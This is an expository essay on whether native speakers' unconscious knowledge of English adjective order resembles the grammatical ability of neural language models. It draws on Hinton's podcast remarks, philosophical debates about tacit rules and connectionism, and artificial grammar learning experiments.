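# Intuitive grammar in native speakers and in neural language models

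## The argument from adjective order to language models

Native speakers follow the grammar of their language without consulting rules, and often cannot state them. An English speaker says "a great green dragon" and immediately hears that "a green great dragon" is wrong, but usually has no idea why. Such judgments are *intuitive*, meaning that speakers are unaware of the steps that produced them. Neural language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce grammatical English, though nobody programmed the grammar into them. One might conclude that speakers and models share one kind of ability.

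That thought came up when the political scientist Yascha Mounk interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, on a podcast. The transcript, Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 30 October 2025, according to Mounk's list of episodes. Hinton had divided human thinking into deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which takes effort, and immediate intuition, which normally takes none. To illustrate intuition, he offered two absurd statements, that all dogs are female and all cats are male, and that all dogs are male and all cats are female. He said that most men in his culture immediately find the second less wrong, without using logic.

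The adjective example comes from Mounk, who replied that English speakers know it is "the little warm red house" and not "the warm little red ...". A competent ten-year-old speaker does this automatically, and so does ChatGPT, "whatever exactly 'automatic' means here". Hinton agreed. He added that the models start with no innate knowledge of language and learn grammar extremely well by seeing a great deal of it, so in his view nobody needs innate knowledge. The linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) had already objected to an earlier version of that claim, arguing that children learn from several orders of magnitude less data. The argument about adjectives does not depend on Hinton's claim about innate knowledge.

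### The argument in six steps

Neither man set out a formal argument. Their remarks suggest one, though, and it is easier to test when written out:

1. Native speakers of English put adjectives in a particular order.
2. Most of them cannot state the pattern.
3. So they do not apply it consciously.
4. So an intuitive, non-conscious system produces the order.
5. Language models follow the same order, though nobody gave them the rule.
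6. So language models have the same kind of ability as native speakers.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 are observations, and the other steps are inferences. Most of the difficulty is in the inferences, but the observations also need some care.

Researchers can check whether speakers follow the order by counting phrases in large collections of text, or by collecting *acceptability judgments*, in which people say which of two phrases sounds better. The usual list comes from the writer Mark Forsyth: opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material, purpose. He says that every English speaker uses this order and almost none could write it out. The pattern is looser than popular versions like this one suggest. Language Log's *Big bad modifier order* pointed out that "big bad wolf" violates the list.

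J. R. R. Tolkien is a good witness for the second half of that remark. At about seven he wrote a story about a dragon, and his mother told him that one could not say "a green great dragon". "I wondered why, and still do," wrote Tolkien (1955), in *Letter to the poet, W.H. Auden, 7 Jun 1955*, by which time he was a professor of English at Oxford. (The anecdote is slightly awkward for the first half. A native speaker of seven had, after all, put the adjectives the other way round.)

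A language model's output shows whether it follows the order. Programmers did not give the models the rule, but the training text may have. Much of that text comes from the web, where the rule has circulated widely. NHPR's *BBC Editor Highlights Often Overlooked English Language Rule* (2016) reported that a journalist's tweet of Forsyth's list that year drew around 50,000 retweets. The training text of a model trained on the web almost certainly includes an explicit statement of the rule. The best evidence on whether that statement plays any part when the model writes "little red house" comes from experiments in which researchers control the training text.

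People may fail to put a rule into words because they are unaware of it, because they are aware of it only briefly, or because they lack the vocabulary. Being unable to state a rule is therefore not enough to show that someone does not apply it consciously. Psychologists look for independent evidence by teaching people made-up grammars and testing what they know they have learned, and by recording brain responses to errors that participants did not notice.

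If speakers apply the pattern without awareness, it is still unclear whether they use a stored rule, remembered phrases, or a set of weighted preferences. Tests with invented words can help show whether speakers rely on remembered phrases, because nobody can have memorised a phrase containing a word that did not exist. Evidence from brain-damaged patients and second-language learners bears on whether a separate system is involved, and philosophers dispute whether the idea of an unconscious rule is coherent.

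Hinton rejects the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of inborn grammar, but both think people acquire grammar without being aware of it. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 essay, Chomsky and two co-authors write that a child builds a grammar "unconsciously, automatically and speedily from minuscule data". Hinton and Chomsky disagree about whether the child ends up with a system of logical principles, as Chomsky thinks, or a pattern of connection strengths between neurons, as Hinton does.

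The last inference, from the same behaviour to the same kind of ability, is the boldest. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both get 408 for 17 × 24, but they use different methods. Hinton himself told Mounk that how closely the brain's learning resembles a language model's is "a huge open question". He thinks the two are quite similar at a very abstract level, since both must determine which connections to strengthen, but he also pointed out that their circumstances differ greatly. The biggest models have about a trillion connections and trillions of examples to learn from, while a person has perhaps a hundred trillion connections and lives for about two billion seconds. To find out whether the abilities are alike, researchers have to look inside the models, test them on unfamiliar material and compare their behaviour with their own descriptions of it.

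So the argument treats three questions as one: whether native speakers apply their grammar without awareness, whether that grammar consists of rules, and whether language models have the same competence. Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the second if they think speakers order adjectives unconsciously, by analogy with phrases they have heard. Neither answer would settle the third question.

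### How a language model learns an order nobody taught it

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training starts from random strengths. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word that might come next (or every piece of text, which may be part of a word). The right answer is whatever comes next in the text, so, as Hinton explained to Mounk, training can use trillions of examples without anyone labelling them. Suppose the text is "the little red house", and after "the little" the network gives "red" a probability of 0.3 per cent. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for all the connections at once, whether a slightly higher or lower strength would have made "red" more probable, and each connection then changes by a tiny amount in that direction. After enough repetitions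 the network predicts well, although nobody has entered a rule about size and colour. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is trained further in how to answer its users, but its grammar comes mainly from learning to predict text.

Because the network gives a probability for each next word, it also gives one for a whole sequence, its *string probability*. One multiplies the probabilities along the way. With "the" as the starting point:

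P(little red house | the) = P(little | the) × P(red | the little) × P(house | the little red)

The vertical bar means "given that the text so far is". To use invented figures, if the three factors for "the little red house" are 0.002, 0.004 and 0.02, their product is 0.00000016. For "the red little house" they might be 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.02, which gives 0.000000004. Both products are tiny, as they are for nearly any exact sequence of words, but the first is forty times the second, and that ratio measures how strongly the model favors the first phrase. The two phrases form a *minimal pair*, meaning that they differ in one small respect and only one is acceptable. Researchers compare such pairs because a string's probability reflects everything that makes a wording likely, including grammar. For example, "the little mauve house" would score lower than "the little red house" because "mauve"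 is a rare word.

### What a speaker knows

The argument concerns grammar in the linguists' sense, which is the patterns that speakers in fact follow, such as putting size before colour. Schools also use the word for rules about how people ought to write, such as the old ban on splitting an infinitive, which fluent speakers routinely break. Teachers may also teach the adjective pattern to foreign learners.

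In the NHPR broadcast, Cassie Werber, a journalist at Quartz, asked listeners to imagine a Hungarian counterpart to Mounk's ten-year-old, trying to learn the English order. Quartz's *How non-English speakers are taught this crazy English grammar rule you know* reports that Hungarian students memorize the list and think it through whenever they need more than one adjective. The English child has *implicit knowledge*, which philosophers also call tacit knowledge. It shows in what she does, but she cannot put it into words. The Hungarian child has *explicit knowledge*, which means he can recite the rule. He may still break it in conversation, just as learners who can state that English verbs take an -s after "she" will still say "she walk" when they are in a hurry. Given time, though, both children write "little red house", and a reader cannot tell from the phrase which of them wrote it. For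 the same reason, correct output alone cannot show what kind of knowledge a language model has.

Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows of the language, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. "That cats is eating the mouse" is bad because English grammar excludes it. "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed" sounds at least as bad, but many linguists hold that the grammar allows it (the man fed the dog, the dog chased the cat, the cat meowed) and that it sounds bad because it overloads the listener's memory. Some linguists reject the distinction, objecting that it lets awkward facts be dismissed as performance. The distinction still matters for models, which may get a sentence wrong because they lack the grammar or because of how the researchers posed the question.

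### Intuitive, unconscious and automatic

A native speaker who hears "a green great dragon" is conscious of the phrase and conscious that it sounds wrong, but not of how she got from one to the other. In *Automaticity*, a review of the psychological research, Moors (2015) defines being conscious of a process as being conscious of its input, its output and the transition between them. If any of these is missing, the process counts as unconscious. An intuitive judgment is therefore a conscious result of a process that is at least partly unconscious, so it is imprecise to say that native speakers judge sentences unconsciously.

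"Automatic" has yet another meaning. An automatic process runs without intention, effort or much attention, but it can still be conscious. A practised driver takes a bend almost without effort and knows that she is steering. Moors treats lack of control, lack of consciousness, efficiency (needing little attention) and speed as separate features, and advises writers always to specify which they mean when they call a process automatic. Mounk was right to hedge, because it is easy to establish that ChatGPT is fast but much less clear what it would mean for ChatGPT to order adjectives with little attention or without intending to.

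Hinton's contrast between intuition and reasoning combines these features. He took it from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who calls the two System 1 and System 2. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman writes that System 1 works quickly and automatically, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control. His examples include completing the phrase "bread and…" and understanding simple sentences. System 2 directs attention to work that demands it, such as multiplying 17 by 24. In these terms, the English child orders adjectives with System 1, while the Hungarian child uses System 2, at least at first.

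In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, an interview recorded in January 2023, Hinton said, "What neural nets are good at is intuitive thinking," and added that the big chatbots were not so good at explicit reasoning. By the time he spoke to Mounk, he thought that models reasoned quite well, by predicting words, looking back at them and predicting more. A current model can therefore write out a grammar rule and work from it, much as the Hungarian child does, so a test of its "intuition" has to exclude that possibility.

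Kahneman's two-system scheme supports the argument less than it seems to. He says he means it as a description, not an explanation. Saying that System 1 puts "little" before "red" means that speakers do it quickly and without effort, but doesn't explain how they do it.

Critics go further and doubt that the features belong together. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control fall into two clusters, and they want psychologists to drop the division. *Dual Process Theory* (2022) notes that even six two-way features would allow 64 combinations. The strong form of the scheme recognises only two of them. Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) defended the approach in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, answering that a dual-process theory doesn't need the features to align and could rest on a single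 defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a feature correlated with nothing else yields no predictions. They also quoted passages in which the defenders themselves describe one type of thinking as fast, effortless and unconscious.

The defenders' reply may save their theory, but it does not help the argument about adjectives, which can infer "unconscious" from "effortless" only if the features occur together. Sherman and Klein (2023) conclude that researchers must test which features a given process has. An experiment showing that speakers order adjectives within a fraction of a second, or that they keep doing it correctly while counting backwards, would not establish what they were aware of.

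## What it shows that speakers cannot state the rules

To stay upright, a cyclist must turn the handlebars so that the curvature of her path is proportional to the angle of her lean divided by the square of her speed. Few cyclists have heard of this rule, and those who have cannot use it while riding. In *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa (1991) places cases like hers between two simpler ones: a falling stone, which conforms to the law of gravity without knowing it, and a cook who knows a recipe by heart and follows it. The cyclist might be like the stone, or she might know her rule as the cook does but be unaware of it.

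A native speaker who says "little red house" presents the same problem. She may have a rule in her mind that she applies without being aware of it. Her mind may reach the order in some way that involves no such rule. Or she may have a skill that a grammarian can describe with rules, although nothing in her mind represents them, in the way that the words of a recipe represent the steps of cooking. Each of these fits the fact that she cannot say why "red little house" sounds wrong. (The last two can also be true together, since a skill needs some mechanism.)

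### Rules applied without awareness

Chomsky has held since the 1960s that every speaker knows the grammar of her language, even though linguists describe it in technical terms she has never come across. One good reason to believe him is that speakers can understand and judge sentences that are new to them. Nobody remembers hearing the phrase "the little mauve submarine", but any English speaker knows what it means and that "little" goes before "mauve". Speakers could do this if they knew the words and how to combine them, but not if they had only memorized sentences. The obvious rival explanation is that they draw analogies with phrases they remember. This is one of six arguments for tacit knowledge in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*.

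In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people can know rules they cannot state. He pictured a little man in the head who consults a manual whenever his owner ties her shoes, to illustrate the idea that the mind contains the instructions in some form. Suppose a woman can speak English but cannot say how she does it, and the best machine simulation of her speech works by running through a list of instructions. Similar effects generally have similar causes, so Fodor concluded that she runs through those instructions too, and that she must know them, even if only tacitly, because she uses them.

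The principle about causes is sensible but fallible, as the calculator and the schoolchild show. The last step of the argument about adjectives also relies on it, inferring the same kind of ability from the same phrases. Fodor's conclusion depends on what the best simulation is. The computer programs of 1968 were lists of explicit instructions. The programs that now come closest to fluent English are language models, and nobody gave them a list of grammatical instructions. Fodor's principle, applied to them, would suggest that speakers don't use such a list either, unless the models have built the equivalent of one during training.

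Thomas Nagel, another philosopher, looked for evidence in how speakers react when shown a rule. He thought that they often recognise a well-formulated grammatical rule "from the inside", as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to recognise a feeling as one he has had all along. The popularity of Forsyth's adjective list looks like an example. But Stephen Stich, in a 1971 reply also covered by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubted that such recognition extends very far, because most of the rules linguists propose are too abstract for ordinary speakers to recognise. Readers may also feel that they knew Forsyth's list all along simply because they tried it on a few phrases and each one sounded right. Nagel did not want to count recognition based on observing one's own responses, but it is hard to see how readers could tell the difference.

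In *Why Do Humans Have Linguistic Intuition?*, Scott-Phillips disputes Chomsky and Nagel's assumption that when a phrase sounds wrong, the speaker has detected a breach of grammar. He asks why humans would have evolved to feel that "I don't want going to the cinema" is wrong when its meaning is clear. He argues that people unconsciously presume that anything communicative is as relevant as it could be, and that a sentence sounds wrong when it logically could not meet that presumption. The feeling would then be a by-product of interpreting what others mean, and humans may have no separate sense of grammaticality. Scott-Phillips still credits speakers with a huge stock of *constructions*, pairings of a form with a communicative function. If he is right, speakers know a grammar, but we cannot simply infer its rules from their feelings about sentences.

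### The intuitive processor

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) makes the most detailed case against unconscious rules. Connectionists explain thinking with neural networks, the family of systems that includes language models. Smolensky starts with two notional machines in the mind. The *conscious rule interpreter* follows verbal instructions one at a time. Such instructions are useful to a culture because many people can use them, check each other's results and perform a task before they have any experience of it. The Hungarian child reciting the adjective list is using the conscious rule interpreter. The *intuitive processor* produces fluent speech, perception and practised movement.

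Cognitive scientists had traditionally assumed that intuition works in the same way as conscious rule-following, except that people are not conscious of it. Smolensky calls this the *unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis*. It claims that the intuitive processor steps through rules in a language-like form, and that the symbols in those rules stand for roughly the concepts people use when they think consciously about the task. For adjective order, the mind would contain something like "put the size word before the colour word", with one symbol for size and another for colour.

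Smolensky rejects both claims but admits that he has little against them. His reasons are that artificial intelligence programs built on the hypothesis had been brittle, nobody had managed to write down common sense as rules, and the hypothesis had revealed almost nothing about how brains represent knowledge. He says that he is formulating an alternative, not arguing for it, and that connectionists are following a hunch.

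His alternative, the *subsymbolic hypothesis*, has three parts:

- The state of the intuitive processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit. Equations determine how the numbers change, and the connection strengths in those equations are what the processor knows.
- A concept such as "red" is a pattern of activity across many units. Each unit takes part in many patterns, so no single unit means "red".
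- A complete and precise account of the processor is generally possible only at the level of the units. Descriptions that use ordinary concepts, including rules about size and colour, are approximations.

Each connection acts as a *soft constraint*. A positive connection from one unit to another favours activating the second when the first is active, and a stronger connection favours it more. A hard rule that size precedes colour would exclude "red little house" in every case, but other constraints can outweigh a soft one, so no conclusion follows from it alone. Adding a new soft constraint can also reverse a conclusion that the network reached before.

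Smolensky uses an example to show how a mass of preferences could produce something as orderly as grammar. He and a colleague built a network to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when one of the resistances increases. Many units each encode one combination of changes in current, voltage and resistance that Ohm's law permits, but no unit contains the law itself. The network settles into the state that best fits all of these combinations and the question. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always gets the right answer. "It's as though the model had those laws written down inside it," Smolensky writes. But given contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, and given too little time, it makes more mistakes. He concludes that hard rules can describe such a system's competence even though its performance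 comes entirely from soft constraints.

This is weak evidence about English, because the circuit was tiny and its builders put the knowledge in by hand instead of having the network learn it. But it does show that behaviour which looks rule-governed under good conditions need not come from stored rules, and that a researcher who wants to know whether it does should look at how the system behaves under bad conditions.

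Smolensky also offers an explanation of why fluent speakers have nothing to report. A learner can store a verbal rule as a pattern of activity, retrieve it and carry it out, but he can retrieve rules only slowly and one at a time. With practice, the network develops direct connections from the situation to the response, which eventually produce the answer before he can retrieve the first rule. Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, conjectures that people are conscious only of patterns that stay stable for about a tenth of a second. The learner would be aware of a rule because its pattern has to stay in place while he carries it out, but the direct connections produce no such pattern. If that is right, the native speaker cannot state her rule because no statement of it ever forms in her mind, whereas for Fodor she has the instructions but cannot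 access them.

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's article, Stich thought this would come close to meaning that there are no rules at all. He compared mental symbols to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists believed to be heat. Caloric theory made good predictions for decades, but physicists replaced it with a theory of moving molecules and concluded that there was no such fluid. Stich argued that if Smolensky's networks turn out to predict behaviour better than theories built on symbols, then mental symbols do not exist either. He admitted that people can reject a theory without rejecting the things it describes. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody decided that the planets were unreal. Stich called the choice between these comparisons "a judgment call".

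Smolensky himself prefers a gentler comparison, with the way quantum mechanics explains where classical mechanics works and where it fails. He thinks the science of language should go on stating laws in words as far as it can. He is attacking the practice of modelling mental processes as symbol-manipulating programs, and he explicitly excludes formal theories of grammar from that attack. So someone could accept his whole article and still keep Chomsky's grammar as a description of what speakers know, while denying that they work through it step by step. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) presents a version of this position as the standard connectionist one. On this view, a theory of competence describes an idealised part of what a network does, and the network has no knowledge of the theory, explicit or tacit.

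### A skill that fits the rules

The philosopher W. V. Quine had already pressed Chomsky on the difference between rules that describe what speakers say and rules that cause it. He imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammar books, which permit exactly the same sentences. Both sets of rules fit what every boy says, but each set guides only the boys who learned it. Which rules guide a boy depends on which book he studied. Native speakers used no book, so Quine asked what could make it true that one grammar guides them and an equivalent one does not.

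One response is that no grammar guides speakers. The philosopher Michael Devitt wrote in 1996 that competence in a language is a skill, a matter of knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is true. He developed this view in *Ignorance of Language* (2006), where he argues that a grammar is a theory of the language rather than of the speaker's mind, and that there is no good evidence that speakers represent its rules. Similarly, an observer may correctly note that a swimmer kicks 75 times a minute even if the swimmer has no belief about the rate.

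People who take this line often add a regress argument. If understanding English meant knowing statements of its rules, a speaker would first need to understand the language of those statements. Fodor could answer that the statements are in an inborn mental code, which the brain runs without interpreting it. But that answer concedes that the brain carries out some processes without a further rule for how to do so. De Sousa makes the point with Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts "p" and "if p then q", but refuses to conclude "q" until Achilles adds the rule of inference as another premise, then another premise to license the use of that one, and so on for ever. Every reasoner must follow some rules just because of how it works. Putting size before colour could be one of these, but the story is no reason to think so.

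John Searle's objection is more radical. In 1969 he described speaking a language as a highly complex kind of rule-governed behaviour, but he later argued that the deeper rules of Chomsky's grammar are not mental states at all. He held that an unconscious mental state must be capable of becoming conscious, and that no speaker could ever become aware of following these rules. On his view the brain contains neurons that produce grammatical speech, and talk of further unconscious rules adds nothing.

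De Sousa thinks that few people still accept such a condition, and replies with a 1973 experiment by Lackner and Garrett. Listeners heard a different message in each ear and attended to only one. The ignored message still influenced how they understood an ambiguous sentence in the other ear, though they were unaware of it. This is good evidence that people process language unconsciously, but it does not answer Searle's objection, because the listeners could have become conscious of the ignored message by switching their attention. The objection is partly about what should be called "mental". A brain state that puts size words before colour words would still produce "little red house" even if Searle refused to call it a rule.

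### What tacit knowledge has to explain

If speakers do have grammatical rules in their minds, they do not have them in the way they have ordinary beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives two reasons. People can normally report their beliefs, and they can combine almost any belief with any other to draw conclusions. States that store grammar fail on both counts, so Stich calls them *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief. To adapt one of his examples, suppose that a man accepts the bet "if English puts size before colour, I owe you ten pounds". Even if his language system contains precisely that rule, he will not conclude that he owes the money. He has to say a few phrases to himself and notice the pattern first. (Stich assumed for the sake of argument that speakers store such rules, and said in a footnote that he suspected they do not.)

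The philosopher Gareth Evans agreed that these states are not beliefs. Someone who believes that the soup contains cyanide may refuse it, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies, but she can use a tacitly known rule of grammar only for language. Evans also saw how to give tacit knowledge some content beyond behaviour. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned the hundred sentences separately, and another might have learned the twenty words and a way of combining them. Both would say and understand the same things. But if they each learned an eleventh name from a single sentence, only the second speaker could use it with the other nine predicates. And if an injury destroyed the second speaker's grasp of one name, she would lose all ten sentences containing it.

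This is a fair answer to Quine. As Wright (1986) explains the view, knowing a grammar tacitly means having certain dispositions, and the right grammar is the one whose structure matches that of the physical states underlying them. Two grammars that permit the same sentences can therefore yield different predictions about learning and brain damage. Evans's test requires only that the same state be at work in all the sentences a rule covers, not that anything like a written rule exist in the head.

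That makes it easier for a network to pass. The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a stricter definition and denied that neural networks could meet it. Budding (2025) argues that he was wrong about large language models because their architecture has features that satisfy his conditions. Researchers have found grammatical information inside such models, but that alone does not show that the models use it as Davies requires. A model that met his definition could still have a different grammar from a speaker's, since the two could have tacit knowledge of different things.

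### Systematic thought

A stronger challenge to Smolensky concerns what his networks can explain. People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought in general is *systematic* in this way, and that the best explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, which the mind can rearrange. On their view, if a network's states lack such parts, its ability to represent both thoughts is an accident. If the states do have them, the network is only the hardware for a system of symbols, and the psychological theory is still the old one of symbols and rules.

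Smolensky replied that the first half of this applies only to networks in which each unit stands for a whole concept. When concepts are patterns across many units, a state can have parts. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern for coffee, with features such as hot liquid, burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee gives quite a different pattern, without the porcelain. The coffee patterns have enough in common for the network to treat them in similar ways, but they are not copies of one symbol. The network would be mere hardware only if a symbolic program described its behaviour exactly and completely, and he denied that there is one. He conceded that if there were, his research programme would have suffered "a genuine defeat".

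Smolensky's later work supplies more of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor* (2012) shows how to use an operation called the tensor product to combine a list of numbers for "Frodo" with another for the role of subject. The result is then added to a similar combination for "lives" as predicate. Because the code includes each word's role, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get different codes. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had objected to this method in 1990, arguing that components which a mathematician can recover from a sum are not really present in it, and so cannot cause anything.

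Neither side has clearly won the dispute. De Sousa suggests that Fodor and Pylyshyn ask for too much, since the laws of nature are highly systematic even though nature does not manipulate symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does give good reason to think that whatever goes on in a speaker's mind has structure, but it does not by itself show that the speaker has stored a rule about adjectives.

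### Two ways to order "small red box"

An invented example shows how close the rival accounts can be. Suppose one speaker has a list in her mind: opinion, size, age, colour, material. To describe a box that is red and small, she finds the class of each adjective, puts the adjectives in the order of the list, and says "small red box".

A second speaker has no list, only three preferences with weights. She prefers size before colour (weight 3), a shorter word before a longer one (weight 1), and, when one adjective is enough to tell the listener which object she means, to put that adjective first (weight 4). Each phrase loses points for the preferences it violates:

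score = −(3 × S + 1 × L + 4 × D)

Here S is 1 if the phrase violates the size preference and 0 otherwise. L and D are defined the same way for length and for the distinguishing adjective. She says the phrase with the higher score.

If there is only one box on the table, she needs neither adjective to pick it out and D is 0. "Small red box" puts the longer word first and scores −1. "Red small box" puts colour before size and scores −3. So she says "small red box", just like the speaker with the list. Now suppose the table holds several small boxes and only one is red.

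| Phrase | One box | Several small boxes, one red |
|---|---|---|
| small red box | −1 | −1 − 4 = −5 |
| red small box | −3 | −3 |

The speaker with the weights now asks for "the red small box", while the speaker with the list still asks for "the small red box". Experiments and counts of phrases are needed to find out whether real speakers ever say "the red small box".

Even if they do, a defender of the list could add an exception for adjectives that single something out, and the two accounts would agree again. Small differences in strength are harder to patch. If the last weight were 2 instead of 4, both phrases would score −3 in the second situation, and one would expect the speaker to hesitate or to say now one and now the other. A list with an exception gives no reason to expect that. Equally, if the weight on size before colour were 10, no combination of the other two could outweigh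 it and the preferences would behave exactly like a rule. Smolensky reports a general result of this kind: for any grammar made of rules that rewrite one string of symbols as another, there is a set of numerical penalties that permits exactly the same language. (The example is also kinder to rules than his networks are. Its preferences mention size and colour, while a single connection in one of his networks has no such meaning.)

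Neither of these speakers could tell a foreigner why she says "small red box". Their inability shows that they are probably not keeping some formulation of the rule in mind and working from it, as the Hungarian child does. Someone who cannot give even a rough version of a rule in her own words is unlikely to be following it consciously. She might have had a passing thought that she can no longer report, but on the whole step 3 of the argument is reasonable. Step 4 is also reasonable if "an intuitive, non-conscious system" means only that something outside her awareness produces the order. That something could still contain rules. Hinton may be right that it consists of connection strengths, but he needs other evidence for that, because Chomsky also expects speakers to be unable to state the rules.

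## Experiments on learning a grammar without noticing it

Native speakers learn their grammar so early in life, and from so much speech, that researchers cannot ask them what they noticed at the time. Psychologists therefore invent small grammars that no learner has seen before, teach them within about an hour, and question the learners immediately afterwards.

The psychologist George Miller began a project of this kind with Chomsky in 1957. According to *L'apprentissage implicite* (Nicolas, 1996), Miller assumed that people discover the rules of such a grammar by testing hypotheses. Arthur Reber, then a student at Brown University, doubted that children learn to speak by consciously testing hypotheses. He kept Miller's type of grammar but hid it from his participants, who thought they were in a memory experiment.

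### Reber's letter strings

The grammar is a network of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Nicolas compares it to a road map on which the points are towns and the arrows are one-way streets. A traveller writes down the letter of each street she takes, and when she reaches her destination she has written a grammatical string. If no route produces a string, it is ungrammatical. Here is a tiny invented example:

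| From | Letter | To |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M | A |
| Start | V | B |
| A | T | A again |
| A | V | Finish |
| B | X | C |
| C | R | C again |
| C | M | Finish |

Suppose someone has memorised MV, MTTV, VXM and VXRM, and now sees two new strings, MTTTV and VXTM. MTTTV is grammatical because M leads from Start to A, the T street loops back to A and can be taken three times, and V leads to Finish. VXTM is ungrammatical because V leads to B and X leads to C, where the only streets out are R and M. This small map yields an unlimited number of strings because a traveller can go round the T and R loops any number of times.

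Reber published his results in 1967. In his first experiment, people who memorised strings from a grammar like this one (his was somewhat larger) learned new strings from it more easily than other people learned random strings. In the second, participants memorised grammatical strings, and Reber told them only afterwards that the strings followed rules, without saying what the rules were. He then showed them 44 new strings, half of them grammatical, and asked which ones fitted the rules. They got 79 per cent right, where guessing would give 50, but they could not report the rules.

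Reber concluded that the participants had absorbed the rules of the grammar unconsciously. Critics have disputed both that they learned rules and that they were unaware of what they had learned.

The 50 per cent baseline is also open to doubt. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* points out that grammatical strings may look more grammatical even to someone who has studied nothing. In one of the experiments described below, people who had seen no grammatical strings scored significantly above 50 per cent. A careful experimenter therefore compares learners with a control group instead of with 50 per cent.

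In 1976 Reber reported that looking for the rules could be a disadvantage. He told some participants that the strings had a structure and asked them to look for it. They memorised the strings less well than people told only to memorise them, and classified new ones less accurately, presumably because most of the rules they came up with were wrong. Other researchers have not always found this. In Perruchet and Pacteau's *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990), people looking for rules got 60 per cent correct and those memorising got 63 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Reber later found that looking for rules helped if he laid the strings out so that their structure was easy to see.

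So people can learn something about a grammar without intending to. But as Moors's review made clear, lack of intention and lack of awareness are separate features. Someone who sets out only to memorise letters may still notice that T often follows M.

### Grammar or letter pairs

Perruchet and Pacteau suspected that participants had done little more than notice common letter pairs. They had one group of students study 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes, while another group spent the same time studying a list of letter pairs taken from those strings. Pairs that were common in the strings, such as XV, were also common in the list. The pair group never saw a whole string, so they could not have worked out the whole grammar. Both groups then judged the same new strings. Some of these began with an illegal letter, which the pair group had no way to detect. On the rest, the pair group got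 61 per cent right and the string group got 59 per cent.

The tiny grammar above shows why pairs are so useful. Someone who remembers only the pairs in the four memorised strings will accept MTTTV, because she has seen MT, TT and TV, and will reject VXTM, because XT and TM are new. Both answers are correct, even though she knows nothing about the map. She would wrongly accept a string such as MVXM, because all its pairs are familiar and it begins and ends with permissible letters, but on the map the route that starts with MV ends there.

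In a second experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau used both ungrammatical strings that contained an illegal pair of letters and ungrammatical strings that had a legal pair in the wrong place. They scored students by subtracting the percentage of grammatical strings they wrongly rejected from the percentage of ungrammatical strings they rightly rejected, so guessing gives a score of about zero. Students scored 20 on the strings with illegal pairs, but only 7 on those with misplaced legal pairs. Control students, who had studied the same letters in a scrambled order, scored about zero on both. A score of 7 is too high to be luck, so the students had learned a little about position, mostly at the beginning of the string. But someone who had learned the grammar would have done equally well on both kinds.

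Reber had two pieces of evidence that learning went deeper than this. The first came from a 1977 experiment with Lewis, in which participants studied some strings from a grammar and then solved anagrams by rearranging letters into new grammatical strings. How often each letter pair appeared in their solutions had a correlation of 0.72 with how often it appeared in all the strings the grammar could produce, but only 0.04 with how often it appeared in the strings they had studied. It looked as though people had learned the grammar itself and not just the sample they had seen.

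Perruchet and Pacteau found a more mundane explanation. Reber and Lewis had chosen study strings in which the letter pairs differed little in frequency, which makes a high correlation hard to obtain. The letters in the anagrams also happened to make people more likely to form the pairs that were common in the grammar as a whole. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau then obtained the same pattern from people who had learned only pairs (*A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*).

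Reber's other evidence has held up better. In 1969 he had people memorise strings, then changed all the letters but kept the rules for ordering them. People went on learning about as easily as before, but changing the rules made learning harder. Later experimenters found that people can also classify strings written in new letters, though less accurately than in the old ones. Remembering the letter pair MT would not help them do this, because the new strings contain neither M nor T.

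Transfer to new letters shows that people learn something more abstract than particular letters, but not necessarily a grammar. Lee Brooks and John Vokey argued in 1991 that people can draw an analogy with a single remembered string. Anyone who remembers MTTTV can see that BDDDK is built the same way, with one letter, then a second letter three times, then a third letter. Computer simulations that store only pairs and triples of letters can also transfer to new letters, some of them better than people do.

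### What the learners were aware of

Even if people mostly learn fragments, as the critics say, they might be unaware of them. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, tested this by asking participants for the basis of each judgment instead of for the grammar as a whole. (Theirs was the control group that beat 50 per cent.) Participants underlined the part of a string that made it grammatical, or crossed out the part that made it ungrammatical. Treated as rules, these marks predicted the participants' judgments so well that they left nothing significant for an unconscious grammar to explain. Each participant had their own set of small rules, many of them only partly correct.

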